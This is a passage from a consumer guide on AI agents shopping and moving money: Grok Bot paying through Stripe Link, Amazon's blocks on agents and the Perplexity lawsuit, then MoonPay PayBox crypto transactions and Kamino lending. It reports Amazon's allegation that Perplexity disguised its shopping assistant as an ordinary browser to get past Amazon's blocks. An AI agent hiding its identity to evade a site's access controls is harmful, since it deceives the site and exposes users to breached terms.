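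The agent may also report to Stripe whether it completed the order, was blocked or gave up, and can attach a step-by-step account of what it did on the shop's website. Stripe uses the reports to find checkouts that don't work for agents. The reports are optional, and Stripe asks developers to replace the buyer's email and postal addresses with placeholders.

### Time limits

| What has to happen | Time allowed |
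|---|---|
| The user answers the spend request | 30 minutes in Stripe's documentation; both 30 and 10 minutes in Link's FAQ |
| The agent waits for the answer | 10 minutes by default in Stripe's command-line tool |
| The agent uses a Link Pay Token | Up to 30 minutes, or until the spend request expires |
| The agent uses a single-use card | Until a time recorded with the card, 12 hours after the request in Stripe's sample |
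| The shop collects the final payment | Seven days |
| The user answers an Auto Review card | No time limit if the task began in a chat; 30 minutes for background work |

Link's FAQ is inconsistent about how long the user has to respond to a purchase request. The limit is 30 minutes in its instructions for making a purchase, but 10 minutes in its answer about missed notifications. Stripe's developer documentation supports the 30-minute limit.

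The default settings of Stripe's tool may explain the confusion. An agent that uses them stops checking for an answer after 10 minutes, even though the request stays open for another 20. A user who approves the shoes after 15 minutes could therefore have a valid card but an agent that is no longer checking for it. Stripe warns developers about this gap, and Grok Bot may well wait longer. Until SpaceXAI publishes its own figure, it is safer to answer within 10 minutes, and users who answer later can ask the Bot to check the request again.

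The 12-hour figure for the card is also uncertain, because it comes from the dates in one example. Stripe's sample request is from 15:40 on 12 June 2026, and the card stops working at 03:40 the next morning. The agent types an expiry date of June 2029 in the shop's form. Shops require a date in that format, but it doesn't indicate how long the agent can use the card.

### Cards saved in Grok Bot's Vault

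All of these protections depend on the Bot paying through Link. Grok Bot can also pay with a card saved in its Vault, the part of the app that stores logins and cards. The shop's form accepts either number, but the consequences for the user are very different:

| | Single-use card from Link | Card saved in Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Number the Bot can see | A temporary one | The saved card's own number and security code |
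| Approval | Required for each purchase, unless the user has approved a budget | No separate approval each time |
| After the purchase | The number no longer works | The Bot can use the card again |

SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* describes payment with Vault cards but doesn't mention Link. It advises users who want to approve every payment not to save a card in Vault. If a Bot asks for card details through a Secure Form, a form in the chat for sensitive information, these users should leave the checkbox for saving the card unchecked. In Settings → Vault, they can remove any card they have already saved.

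In an undated, apparently older version of its guide, SpaceXAI told users that the Bot should hand them control of its computer for payment confirmations. According to the 23 November version, users still take over for passkeys and for a bank's card verification, but a card in Vault now "fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time". It is unclear whether the product changed or SpaceXAI only described it more fully.

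Someone who has cards in both Link and Vault should name the payment method in the instruction. For the shoes, the instruction could add, "Pay only with Link, and if Link doesn't work, stop and tell me." Removing the card from Vault is safer because it doesn't rely on the Bot to follow the instruction.

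## When a purchase stalls or the price changes

Telling the Bot to retry a stalled purchase is risky because part of the first attempt may have worked. It is better to first check the Activity page in Link and the order history at the shop. The user can also ask the Bot to look up the status of its spend request and to give the exact wording of any error.

### No approval request appears

If the Bot says it couldn't create a spend request, Link advises users to wait a few minutes and try once more. An earlier open request may be blocking the new one. The user can look for it in Activity and ask the Bot to cancel it if it's no longer needed. If it can't be canceled, Link's support team has to resolve it. Support will need the agent's name, the shop, the amount, the approximate time and the error message, but never the full card number.

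A purchase may also stall because the user still has to prove their identity to Link, has no eligible card on file there, or has reached a spending limit. Stripe lets agents check for limits and outstanding identity checks before they start, which saves the customer a failed approval. SpaceXAI hasn't said whether Grok Bot does this.

Sometimes the Bot hasn't reached Link yet. It may be waiting for an answer to an Auto Review card further up in the chat.

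### The request expires

If nobody answers a request in time, Link charges nothing, and the Bot can send a new one. Stripe marks a request "expired" both when the customer never answers and when the agent never uses the card. If a user approves the shoes in the evening and finds the request expired the next morning, the Bot may have got stuck at the checkout with a valid card.

If the user approves a request after the Bot has stopped checking for an answer, the request may still be usable, so the Bot should look it up before creating another.

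### The bank asks for a check or declines the card

Many banks use 3D Secure, an extra step in which the cardholder confirms an online payment, for example in the bank's app. When the bank asks for this, Link pauses the spend request and gives the agent a web address to show the user. After the user completes the check, the same request continues.

This is the only problem on Stripe's list that leaves the request alive. All the others need a new request, often after the user has fixed something:

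| Problem | What to do before approving a new request |
|---|---|
| The user didn't finish the bank's check | Be ready to finish it this time |
| The bank declined the card | Choose another payment method |
| The saved card needs updating | Update it in Link |
| The shop charged more than the approved amount | Check the new total |
| Link has no eligible payment method | Add one |
| Link needs proof of identity | Complete the identity check |
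| Link refers the user to support | Wait until support has resolved the problem |

Stripe tells agents to let the old request expire rather than cancel it, but Link warns that an active request can block a new one. If the replacement doesn't appear, the first thing to check for is an old request that is still active.

A decline may come with a code from the bank that issued the card. It helps to get this code from the Bot before calling the bank, because "the payment failed" could describe almost any problem in the table.

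### The total rises after approval

The $131 in Stripe's shoe example leaves out sales tax. Suppose the shop adds 8% only after the Bot has entered the card details:

| | Approved | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | $120.00 | $120.00 |
| Shipping | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Tax | None | $9.60 |
| Total | $131.00 | $140.60 |

The user had told the Bot to keep the total under $140, so the Bot should stop and report that the shoes are now too expensive, if only by 61 cents. If the user still wants them, the Bot can raise the existing request, provided that the user has approved it and the card hasn't yet been used successfully. Stripe describes the process for developers:

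1. The Bot changes the amount on the request to 14060, the new total in cents. If it sent only the difference, 960, it would be asking for $9.60 to pay for everything.
2. It can update the price breakdown too, so that the approval screen shows the tax.
3. It asks for approval again, and the user confirms the $140.60.
4. Link increases the authorization, and the card that the Bot already has now covers the higher amount.

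Stripe warns that an increase can fail. The original request then remains usable, but only for $131, which isn't enough for these shoes. Stripe advises canceling it and creating a new one for the full $140.60, which the user must also approve. Until the old hold disappears, a debit card might have both amounts reserved, a total of $271.60.

It may be simpler to ask the Bot whether the shop offers free store pickup or a slower, free delivery option. Without a shipping charge, the shoes and tax come to $129.60, which is within the original approval.

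If a charge exceeds the approved amount, Link requires a new request, so the Bot shouldn't just submit the higher payment. If the user's statement still shows more than they approved, they should contact Link's support team.

### Duplicate requests

If the Bot gets an error after asking Link for $131 and asks again, two requests may appear on the user's phone. A user who thinks the second replaced the first may approve both, which would give the Bot two cards and enough money to buy two pairs of shoes.

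The Bot can prevent this by reusing the first attempt's idempotency key (its unique label), but only if it treats the second attempt as part of the same purchase. If the user types "try again" an hour later and the Bot generates a new key, Link processes the second request as a new one. The Bot does need a new key when it replaces a canceled $131 request with one for $140.60, because the old key would bring back the response for $131.

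SpaceXAI hasn't published how Grok Bot handles these keys. It is safest to deny a second request for the same shop until it is clear what happened to the first. Asking another Bot to take over isn't a good idea either. Bots can work in parallel and have separate conversations, so the second Bot may have no record that the first is still trying to buy the shoes.

Because the card is single-use, a second payment with it should fail if the Bot clicks "Place order" twice, though the shop might still record two orders.

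### The charge is pending but there is no order

A pending $131 charge may be only the hold Link placed when the user approved the request, and the shop may never have received the card number.

Link tells users to ask the shop whether it has an order and a payment. If it has neither, Link's support team can review the payment, and written confirmation from the shop that it has neither will help. The user should do this before approving another request for the same shoes.

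If the shop received the card, it may still be within the seven days it has to collect the payment. A shop that reserved $131 on 10 December would have until 17 December. The user doesn't need to do anything before the deadline, but if the shop hasn't shipped the order by then, it may cancel the order or ask for payment again.

### A refund does not arrive

A shop may send a refund to the single-use card it charged. Link then has to pass the money on to the user's own card or bank account, so the user's bank may show nothing even after the shop has sent the refund.

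Link doesn't state how long a refund takes. It advises users to keep the shop's refund confirmation, with the date, amount and reference number, and to contact support if the money doesn't appear in Activity or in the original account. The Bot can retrieve the payment record, which includes the amount, date and status of any refund.

A shop that looks up orders by card number may ask for the last four digits. The digits on the user's physical card will probably not match, so the user should ask the Bot for the temporary card's digits.

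### A shop shows a CAPTCHA or blocks the Bot

SpaceXAI warns in its Grok Bot FAQ that sites may block automation altogether, require a new login or present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or automatic check meant to distinguish people from programs. It says the Bot should hand these steps to the user rather than bypass them. The user can take control of the Bot's computer, solve the CAPTCHA and let the Bot continue.

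Stripe gives agents 14 labels for reporting what happened at a checkout, and most of them name an obstacle. A person can deal with a CAPTCHA, a login page or a bank check. Other labels cover refusals by a site's firewall or content delivery network, which may reject the Bot's machine before the page loads. Taking control of the machine probably won't help then, because the user would still be on the blocked computer. The user can more easily buy the shoes on a phone or laptop, or send the Bot to another shop, as Link suggests.

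If a CAPTCHA appears after the Bot clicks "Pay now", the user should solve it, then check whether the payment went through before letting the Bot click again.

Stripe is trying to make its checkouts easier for agents to use. Mecozzi and Kaliski (2026), in *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents*, describe speeding up purchases with WebMCP, which lets a web page offer functions directly to an agent in the browser. That should reduce form-filling errors, but it won't help if a shop doesn't want to let agents in.

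More shops will have to decide, because agents are buying more. Stripe's September post, *Helping personal agents shop more intelligently and reliably with Link*, reports 38-fold monthly growth in agent purchases but gives no absolute count. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* page presents the post as an account of shopping with the buyer's approval. Link had opened to agents only in April, so the starting point was probably low. Konrad (2026) reports in *Data* that about 200 agents used Link by mid-October, while Link had 300 million users overall. Neither figure measures how many purchases Grok Bot made or how often it failed.

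### Amazon's block on shopping agents

Amazon is the most important shop that refuses outside agents. On 15 October, an X user posted a screenshot of a warning that appeared when their Grok Bot tried to shop there. According to 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* ("Amazon, the Strictest Father of Agents", 2026), the warning stated that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent breached the terms of use the customer had accepted. The Bot could no longer open the site.

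Another Chinese outlet, 快科技, had mentioned a similar complaint on 11 October. The evidence comes from users' posts, and Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) also traces the story to a claim on X. The block is still plausible, because Amazon had shut out Meta's Muse in September. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that month that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

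Musk replied that users should send Grok Bot to other sites, where it might find lower prices, and gave a LEGO order as an example. He also suggested starting a competitor to Amazon. 财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026) notes that this may have been a serious idea or just a taunt.

Buying elsewhere is reasonable advice for running shoes, which many shops sell, but it is less useful for products sold only on Amazon or for customers who have already paid for Prime delivery. Avoiding Amazon also takes some care, because Amazon owns Zappos, one of the shops in the shoe instruction, although the October complaints were about Amazon's main site.

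### Why shops and agent makers disagree

*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon said it blocked Muse for security, privacy and transparency reasons. 财联社 adds that Amazon wants third-party shopping apps to operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, and that Meta hadn't told Amazon about Muse beforehand. A shop has good reason to want to know whether a person or a program is using a customer's account, especially when the program can place orders.

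Amazon also has commercial reasons. Bishop describes a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship once agents do the shopping. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company, over its shopping agent. According to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and keep showing people ads. The ads argument is plausible, because a "Sponsored" label made all three AI models in the ACES experiments slightly less likely to choose a product.

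Agent makers argue that customers have the right to use a tool to shop in their own accounts. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compares its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details. Amazon replies that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays a page. Both are partly right, because the agent acts on the customer's request but, unlike Safari, also chooses what to buy.

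### The Perplexity case and what it means for Grok Bot

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser to get past Amazon's blocks. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued.

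The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out that order on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges decided that the customer was the one accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool. They also found that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

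*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, arguing that Perplexity's own servers contradict something the company told the Ninth Circuit. This could matter a great deal if the statement was about how Comet connects to Amazon, because the ruling depended on that.

Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. Grok Bot's browser runs in the cloud, so its traffic reaches Amazon from there. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry a greater legal risk. SpaceXAI might still argue that the customer is the one using the cloud machine, but it can't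 count on the Perplexity ruling to protect it.

The ruling also doesn't force Amazon to admit anyone's agent. It deals with the federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law, and leaves Amazon free to set terms of use for its customers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes comments from the law professor Eric Goldman, who asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. The judges were uneasy about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability, and a lawsuit over a pair of shoes seems very unlikely. But the warning in the October screenshot cited terms that the customer had accepted, so it would be safer for a user who sees it to stop the Bot and either buy from Amazon without it or choose another shop.

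## Buying and moving crypto through MoonPay

The shop, Link or the bank can often refund a card payment that goes wrong, but nobody can reverse most crypto transfers, so a Grok user has to catch mistakes before approving a transfer. MoonPay's announcement of PayBox in Grok (the chatbot, not Grok Bot) gives three sample requests that move crypto: "onramp $100 into PYUSD", "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" and "bridge funds to Robinhood Chain". SOL is the main token of the Solana blockchain.

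### Setting up PayBox

MoonPay's *PayBox*, a help page written for users of Claude and ChatGPT, advises people to create their PayBox account before they connect it to a chatbot. Many otherwise go looking for PayBox in the chatbot before they have an account. For a Grok user, the steps are:

1. Sign up on PayBox's website and register a passkey.
2. Create a new crypto wallet there, or import an existing one.
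3. Open the Connectors page on grok.com, select New Connector, then choose Custom.
4. Enter "PayBox" as the name and paste in the server address that MoonPay gives in its announcement.
5. Select Add Connector, sign in to PayBox and authorize the connection.

The user should copy the address from MoonPay's own page, because a connector with a different address would send the user's requests to someone else's server. Afterwards, the user can ask the chatbot, "Is my PayBox connected?"

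A new wallet is empty until the user sends crypto to it from another wallet or buys some with a card after passing MoonPay's identity check. Buying crypto with a card is separate from storing a card in PayBox for Grok to use at shops. MoonPay's announcements describe card storage as part of the product, but its help page still lists payment cards as "coming in a future release".

### From a message to a settled transaction

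MoonPay documents the approval process for PayBox in general, with no separate version for Grok. A request to swap PYUSD for SOL should go through these stages:

1. The user types the request.
2. Grok turns it into a specific operation, with an amount, a network and the program that will carry out the swap, and submits it to PayBox.
3. PayBox checks that the request comes from a connected agent and falls within that agent's permissions.
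4. PayBox notifies the user, who reviews the details and approves or denies them with the passkey.
5. PayBox signs the operation.
6. The network checks the signature, carries out the swap and records the result. PayBox logs the event and gives Grok the outcome.

The fourth stage always happens in PayBox's Always Ask mode, but Autonomous mode skips it for transactions within the user's limits. If Grok changes the amount, destination or program after submitting a request, it has to submit a new one. According to MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs*, an unanswered request expires and Grok can't go ahead with it.

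| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Approve, deny, disconnect Grok, export the wallet's key | Cancel a transfer that the network has settled |
| Grok | See the balance, prepare a transaction, request a signature | See the key, or alter a request that is awaiting approval |
| PayBox | Check the request, sign it, or refuse to sign | Rebuild a lost key or reverse a transfer |
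| The exchange or bridge | Trade or move the tokens on the terms in the signed transaction | Take tokens that the user's signatures don't cover |
| The network | Verify the signature and record the transaction | Check that the price and recipient are the ones the user wanted |

Launchpad Limited, a MoonPay affiliate in the British Virgin Islands, provides PayBox. MoonPay's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow Launchpad to screen addresses and refuse to sign a transaction without notice. The wallet is still self-custodial, because the user can export the key and make the same transfer with other software. But a user who relies on PayBox alone can't make a transfer that Launchpad refuses to sign.

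### Buying, swapping and bridging

Buying crypto with ordinary money is called "onramping". MoonPay charges the user's card or bank account and sends tokens to the wallet. Part of this transaction goes through the banking system, so it involves identity checks and can take longer than the rest.

A swap exchanges one token for another on the same network. MoonPay's software can find a route through decentralized exchanges, which are programs on the blockchain that trade against pools of tokens supplied by other people. MoonPay therefore doesn't have to own the SOL the user receives.

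Bridging moves value from one network to another. Since a token can't leave the network that records it, a bridge typically locks or destroys it on the first network and releases or creates a matching token on the second. MoonPay warns that some bridges deliver a "wrapped" token, a stand-in that the user may have to swap for the standard version. The wallet also may not show a wrapped token until the user adds it by hand.

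MoonPay's sample request to "bridge funds" leaves Grok to work out which token to move, how much and from where. "Bridge 50 USDC from Solana to Base, to my own PayBox wallet" is safer. The network can matter for swaps too. PYUSD exists on both Ethereum and Solana, so a user who buys it on Ethereum and then asks for SOL also needs a bridge, which adds fees. Specifying "PYUSD on Solana" in the first request avoids this.

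At its launch on 29 July, PayBox supported eight named networks, according to MoonPay (2026):

- Solana
- Ethereum
- Hyperliquid
- Tempo
- Base
- Robinhood Chain
- Arbitrum
- Polygon

All the supported blockchains except Solana can run programs written for Ethereum. The Paypers gave the same list when PayBox came to Grok a month later. Bitcoin isn't on the list, although other MoonPay services handle it. MoonPay has promised to add more blockchains.

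Token swaps may have arrived slightly later than the July release suggested. The release used the PYUSD-to-SOL swap as an example, but in The Block's *MoonPay launches PayBox, an AI payment vault for ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), Neeraj Prasad, MoonPay's engineering chief for the product, described swaps as something to add within the next month. The 31 August announcement for Grok presents them as available.

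### How PayBox protects the signing key

A crypto transfer needs a digital signature made with the wallet's private key, which is a secret number. Anyone who copies the key can spend everything in the wallet, so PayBox splits it into shares. Signing requires a minimum number of shares, called the threshold. MoonPay calls this threshold cryptography, or MPC (multi-party computation).

MoonPay hasn't published how many shares PayBox uses, what the threshold is or which signing method it uses. A toy example with three shares and a threshold of two shows the principle. Suppose the key is 7. The system picks a random number, say 5, and calculates the shares as 7 + 5*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 12, 17 and 22.

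Any two shares reveal the key. For example, the first two give 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. One share is not enough, because a key of 3 and a random number of 9 would also give a first share of 12. Real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long and a form of arithmetic in which a single share leaves every possible key equally likely.

The machines can also sign without putting the key back together. In the kind of signature Solana uses, the part that depends on the key has the form *r* + *c* × *k*. Here *k* is the key, *r* is a fresh random number, and *c* is a number calculated partly from the transaction. Suppose *c* is 3 and two machines each choose part of *r*, one 4 and the other 6:

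- The first machine calculates 4 + 3 × (2 × 12) = 76.
- The second calculates 6 − 3 × 17 = −45.
- The sum is 31, which equals 10 + 3 × 7.

Neither machine has seen the whole key, but the result is the same as if one machine had signed with it. Ethereum's usual signatures require a more complicated calculation to do this.

PayBox keeps the shares in secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer's hardware, designed so that neither other software on the machine nor its administrator can read what is inside. A hacker who broke into one server would still have to defeat its enclave to get a share, and would then need enough other shares to reach the threshold.

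The technology comes from Sodot, an Israeli security startup. In April, Bloomberg's *Crypto Firm MoonPay Bets $100 Million for Institutional Push* (2026) reported MoonPay's purchase of the company. MoonPay says Sodot's system secures more than $50 billion in assets and over 10 million wallets. That shows wide use, but outsiders can't judge how independent the key shares are without knowing the threshold or who runs the enclaves.

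Some of the protection also depends on the user. If the user imports an existing wallet, its key was whole before the import, and any old copy still works. Exporting the key from PayBox also creates a complete copy. MoonPay still recommends a backup because it can't rebuild a lost key. For a wallet that Grok will use, it makes sense to create a new one and keep only a small balance there, to limit the loss if a backup is stolen or lost.

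MoonPay claims in its launch release that a compromised phone doesn't let an attacker move funds. This is right about the key, since the phone doesn't hold enough of it to sign. However, a thief who can unlock the phone may be able to use the passkey, and PayBox would treat the approval as valid. Each approval covers one action and then expires, so a thief can't reuse a recorded one.

Splitting the key also doesn't prevent a bad transaction that the user approves. If Grok prepares a transfer to the wrong address and the user confirms it, signing with the shares works as designed and the money goes there.

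### What $100 becomes

MoonPay's first two sample requests look like consecutive steps, buying $100 of PYUSD and then swapping $100 of it for SOL. Fees on the purchase leave the user with less than 100 PYUSD, so the swap would fail or need a top-up. "Swap all my PYUSD to SOL" would work better.

The next table follows $100 paid by card, with everything on Solana. It assumes the fees come out of the $100. The purchase fee is the maximum in MoonPay's *Pricing Disclosure*, which covers MoonPay Europe. The other figures are assumptions, because PayBox doesn't publish its own price list.

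| Cost | Amount | Basis | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase fee, 4.5% | $4.50 | Published maximum | $95.50 |
| Network fee for the purchase | $0.10 | Assumed | $95.40 |
| Price spread on PYUSD, 0.5% | $0.47 | Assumed | $94.93 |
| Swap fee, 0.8% | $0.76 | Assumed, from MoonPay's app | $94.17 |
| Fee to the exchange's token suppliers, 0.2% | $0.19 | Assumed | $93.98 |
| Slippage, 0.5% | $0.47 | Assumed | $93.51 |
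| Network fee for the swap | $0.01 | Assumed | $93.50 |

The user loses $6.50, and more than two thirds of that is the purchase fee. Selling the SOL back to a card could cost up to another 4.5%, which would leave about $89 even if the price of SOL hadn't moved.

The spread is a markup included in the token's price. MoonPay uses a base price of $1 for dollar stablecoins but may charge slightly more, so a buyer might pay $1.005 for each PYUSD. The spread may not appear as a separate fee, but the user can find it by dividing the money left after fees by the number of tokens and comparing the result with the base price.

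Slippage happens when the price moves against an order before it goes through. Suppose SOL costs $100 and Grok shows a quote of 0.9398 SOL. If the price rises to $100.50 before the swap settles, the user receives 0.9351 SOL, worth $93.51 at the quoted price. A large order can also push up the price, although a $100 order is unlikely to do so with a heavily traded token like SOL. Swaps normally include a minimum amount to receive. If the exchange can't deliver it, the swap fails, but the user may still pay the network fee.

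The total could be quite different in practice, for several reasons:

- Swap fee. MoonPay's *How to use swaps* promises no processing fee, only network fees. An older help page for decentralized trading in its app lists MoonPay's fee as 0.8%, with a possible minimum of $0.25. The table uses the higher figure.
- Partner fee. MoonPay may add an "ecosystem fee" for a partner, typically up to 2% and never more than 10%. It hasn't said whether purchases through Grok carry one.
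- Free stablecoin purchases. MoonPay's *MoonAgents*, the page for another of its AI products, advertises "zero fee stablecoin onramps". If PayBox users get the same deal, the largest cost in the table disappears.

Paying by bank transfer can be much cheaper than paying by card. The maximum bank transfer fee is 1%, so on a $1,000 purchase it could reach only $10, while the card fee could reach $45. MoonPay also applies a minimum fee of €3.99 to purchases below a threshold it doesn't state. If $100 is below that threshold, a bank transfer saves very little on a $100 purchase. Very small purchases are expensive with either method, since the minimum fee would take around a fifth of a $20 purchase.

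Someone who only wants SOL should probably buy it directly. This avoids the swap, its slippage and the second network fee, though MoonPay's spread may be wider on SOL than on a stablecoin because SOL's price moves more. It also avoids a problem in the sample plan, where a new wallet that holds only PYUSD may be unable to pay for its first swap because Solana's network fees are payable in SOL. MoonPay's help page lists a shortage of the network's own token as something to check when Grok can read a balance but a request won't go through.

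### What to check before approving

MoonPay promotes the Grok integration as a way to avoid copying addresses between browser tabs. That prevents some errors, but it also makes it easier to approve an address without ever having looked at it. Before using the passkey, the user should check:

- Agent. The request should come from Grok and not from another assistant connected to PayBox.
- Action. A swap should not turn out to be a transfer to somebody else.
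- Token. Anyone can create a token and call it PYUSD. The reliable identifier is the token's contract address, which the issuer publishes.
- Amount. "All my PYUSD" may include more than the latest purchase.
- Network. The same wallet address often works on Ethereum, Base and Arbitrum, so a correct address doesn't prove that the network is correct.
- Destination. Comparing only the first and last few characters isn't enough, because scammers create lookalike addresses.

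PayBox's approval screen shows the agent, the destination, the amount and the expiry time. For wallet operations, it also shows the network, the contract, the function and the value. MoonPay's list of these fields doesn't include how much SOL the user will receive, the guaranteed minimum or the fees. MoonPay promises in its terms to show fees before the user confirms, so the fees may appear elsewhere. If they don't, the user can ask Grok for the quote, the guaranteed minimum and each fee, then compare the quoted SOL price with the price on a public site.

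On Ethereum and similar networks, a swap may need two approvals. The first lets the exchange's program take a particular token from the wallet, and the second carries out the swap. The first approval remains in force until the user revokes it, so it is worth checking how much of the token the program may take, and revoking the approval if the user doesn't plan to trade there again.

### Why a settled transfer is final

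The user can stop a transaction by denying the request or letting it expire. After PayBox signs the transaction and sends it to the network, it usually can't be reversed.

Thousands of computers may keep copies of the same blockchain. Once they have accepted a transaction and added others after it, much of the network would have to agree on a different history to undo it. In practice, the user gets the money back only if the recipient returns it in a new transaction, which a thief or a stranger whose address was entered by mistake may never do. The issuers of PYUSD and USDC can freeze tokens, which occasionally helps in a criminal case, but users can't rely on this to correct an error.

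According to MoonPay's help page on swaps, many swaps between Ethereum-compatible networks take a few seconds, and swaps between those networks and Solana sometimes take less than 10 seconds. Other routes can take minutes. The user can follow a swap's progress by looking up its transaction hash, an identifier, on a public website called a block explorer.

Before sending a large amount to a new address, it is sensible to send a few dollars and confirm that they arrive. The test costs only an extra network fee, and the second transfer should use the same network and address.

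Buyers may not be able to cancel the card payment that starts a purchase, even though it isn't a blockchain transaction. Under MoonPay's *USA Terms of Use* (2026), customers can't cancel, reverse or change an order after submitting it, but MoonPay can delay or cancel it. MoonPay may also hold purchases for up to seven business days, partly to prevent fraud. If one of MoonPay's own swap orders fails, the customer automatically gets a refund minus network fees.

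### Where buying is available

PayBox is available worldwide except in sanctioned countries, and users don't need a MoonPay account to open one. Buying crypto with ordinary money is more restricted, because MoonPay blocks these purchases in countries, states and territories it doesn't support. Solana Compass's report that all Grok users could buy crypto through PayBox is therefore too broad. MoonPay says it reaches 180 countries.

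In the United States, buyers must be at least 18 and live in a state that MoonPay serves. Depending on the order, MoonPay may ask for:

- a name, home address, phone number and date of birth
- a Social Security or taxpayer number
- a government photo ID
- bank account details
- evidence of where the money came from

MoonPay describes the identity check for funding PayBox as a one-time step, but the terms let it ask for more information later. Customers have 14 days to answer such a request. If they miss the deadline or MoonPay can't verify them, it may decline their transactions or suspend their access.

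Someone who already owns crypto can transfer tokens to PayBox from another wallet, which avoids the purchase and usually its identity check. MoonPay's swap service requires no identity check of its own. But swaps aren't available everywhere, and local law may restrict particular tokens, so users should confirm that the swap they want is available before moving money into PayBox for it.

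## Lending and borrowing crypto through Kamino

Users who lend crypto through Grok deposit tokens, usually the stablecoin USDC, in a shared pool and earn interest from the people who borrow from it. Kamino, a lending protocol on the Solana blockchain, runs the pools through programs that accept deposits, make loans and adjust interest rates automatically. Users can also borrow from Kamino with their own crypto as collateral.

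MoonPay added Kamino to PayBox for Claude and ChatGPT on 27 August 2026. MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Kamino, Bringing Onchain Lending to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) lists sample requests such as "lend $500 USDC on Kamino" and "borrow against my SOL". Grok, the chatbot, got the feature four days later. Approval works as it does for a swap.

### Where users can lend

Solana Compass reports that people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia can't use the feature in Grok, Claude or ChatGPT. MoonPay's announcements don't list the countries, but The Paypers reports the company's warning that availability may vary by product, jurisdiction and token.

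The restriction still seems to hold in early December. EconoTimes' *Solana Names Five Projects in MoonPay PayBox Plugin Update* (2026) lists Kamino among PayBox's plugins on 17 November but doesn't mention countries, and MoonPay doesn't appear to have announced a wider rollout. Users should check that the feature works for them before they buy USDC to lend.

Because Grok Bot's purchases are for US users, the people who can buy shoes with it generally can't lend crypto with Grok.

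### How a deposit earns interest

A user who deposits USDC receives kUSDC, a token that represents a share of the pool. According to Kamino, the number of kUSDC tokens stays the same, but each one can be redeemed for more USDC as borrowers pay interest. Users can transfer these tokens, and a user who sends their kUSDC to someone else gives up the deposit.

The deposit rate depends on three numbers:

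deposit rate = borrowing rate × share of the pool on loan × (1 − Kamino's cut)

If borrowers pay 8%, 80% of the pool is on loan, and Kamino keeps 10% of the interest, the deposit rate is 8% × 0.8 × 0.9 = 5.76%. For every $1,000 in the pool, borrowers pay $64 a year on the $800 they have borrowed. Kamino keeps $6.40, and depositors get $57.60. The other $200 earns nothing but stays available for withdrawals.

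Kamino's actual cut on USDC is larger than in the example. Kamino's *How interest rates work* lists it as 15% in the Main Market, its general-purpose group of pools, and 20% in two more specialized markets. A 15% cut would lower the example's deposit rate to 5.44%. Kamino charges no fee for deposits or withdrawals.

Recent rates have mostly been lower than the example. Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026), which Kamino paid for, gives average rates for stablecoins. DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto protocols, publishes a more recent average across 226 pools, but many of those pools hold SOL or other tokens. Kamino also hosts vaults, in which an outside manager spreads deposits across several pools. Staking Rewards and Solana Compass (2026) each give the rate for one USDC vault.

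| Deposit | Yearly rate | Interest on $1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5.76% | $57.60 | Illustration |
| Stablecoins, average for April to June 2026 | 3.62% | $36.20 | Blockworks |
| Stablecoins, end of June | 2.38% | $23.80 | Blockworks |
| All tokens, 28 November | 2.59% | $25.90 | DefiLlama |
| Steakhouse USDC Prime vault, June | 4.27% | $42.70 | Staking Rewards |
| Hyperithm USDC Apex vault, at its launch on 30 June | 6.77% | $67.70 | Solana Compass |

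The last column assumes that the rate stays the same all year, which is unlikely. The Steakhouse vault's rate had been 5.99% only 30 days earlier.

At MoonPay's maximum European rate, the card fee on a $1,000 purchase of USDC would be $45, which is almost two years of interest at 2.38%. Lending therefore makes more sense for someone who already owns USDC or can buy it cheaply by bank transfer.

The request "lend $500 USDC on Kamino" also leaves out which pool to use. DefiLlama lists 15 USDC pools with more than $1 million each, besides the vaults. They belong to separate markets, which accept different collateral and can pay different rates. MoonPay's announcement doesn't explain how the assistant chooses among them. A better request would be:

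> Show me the current deposit rate, the share of deposits on loan and the accepted collateral for USDC in Kamino's Main Market. Then prepare a deposit of 500 USDC there at the variable rate.

Kamino's documentation also describes fixed-rate pools, where depositors commit their money for a set term and have to join a queue if they want to leave early.

### Why the rate can jump

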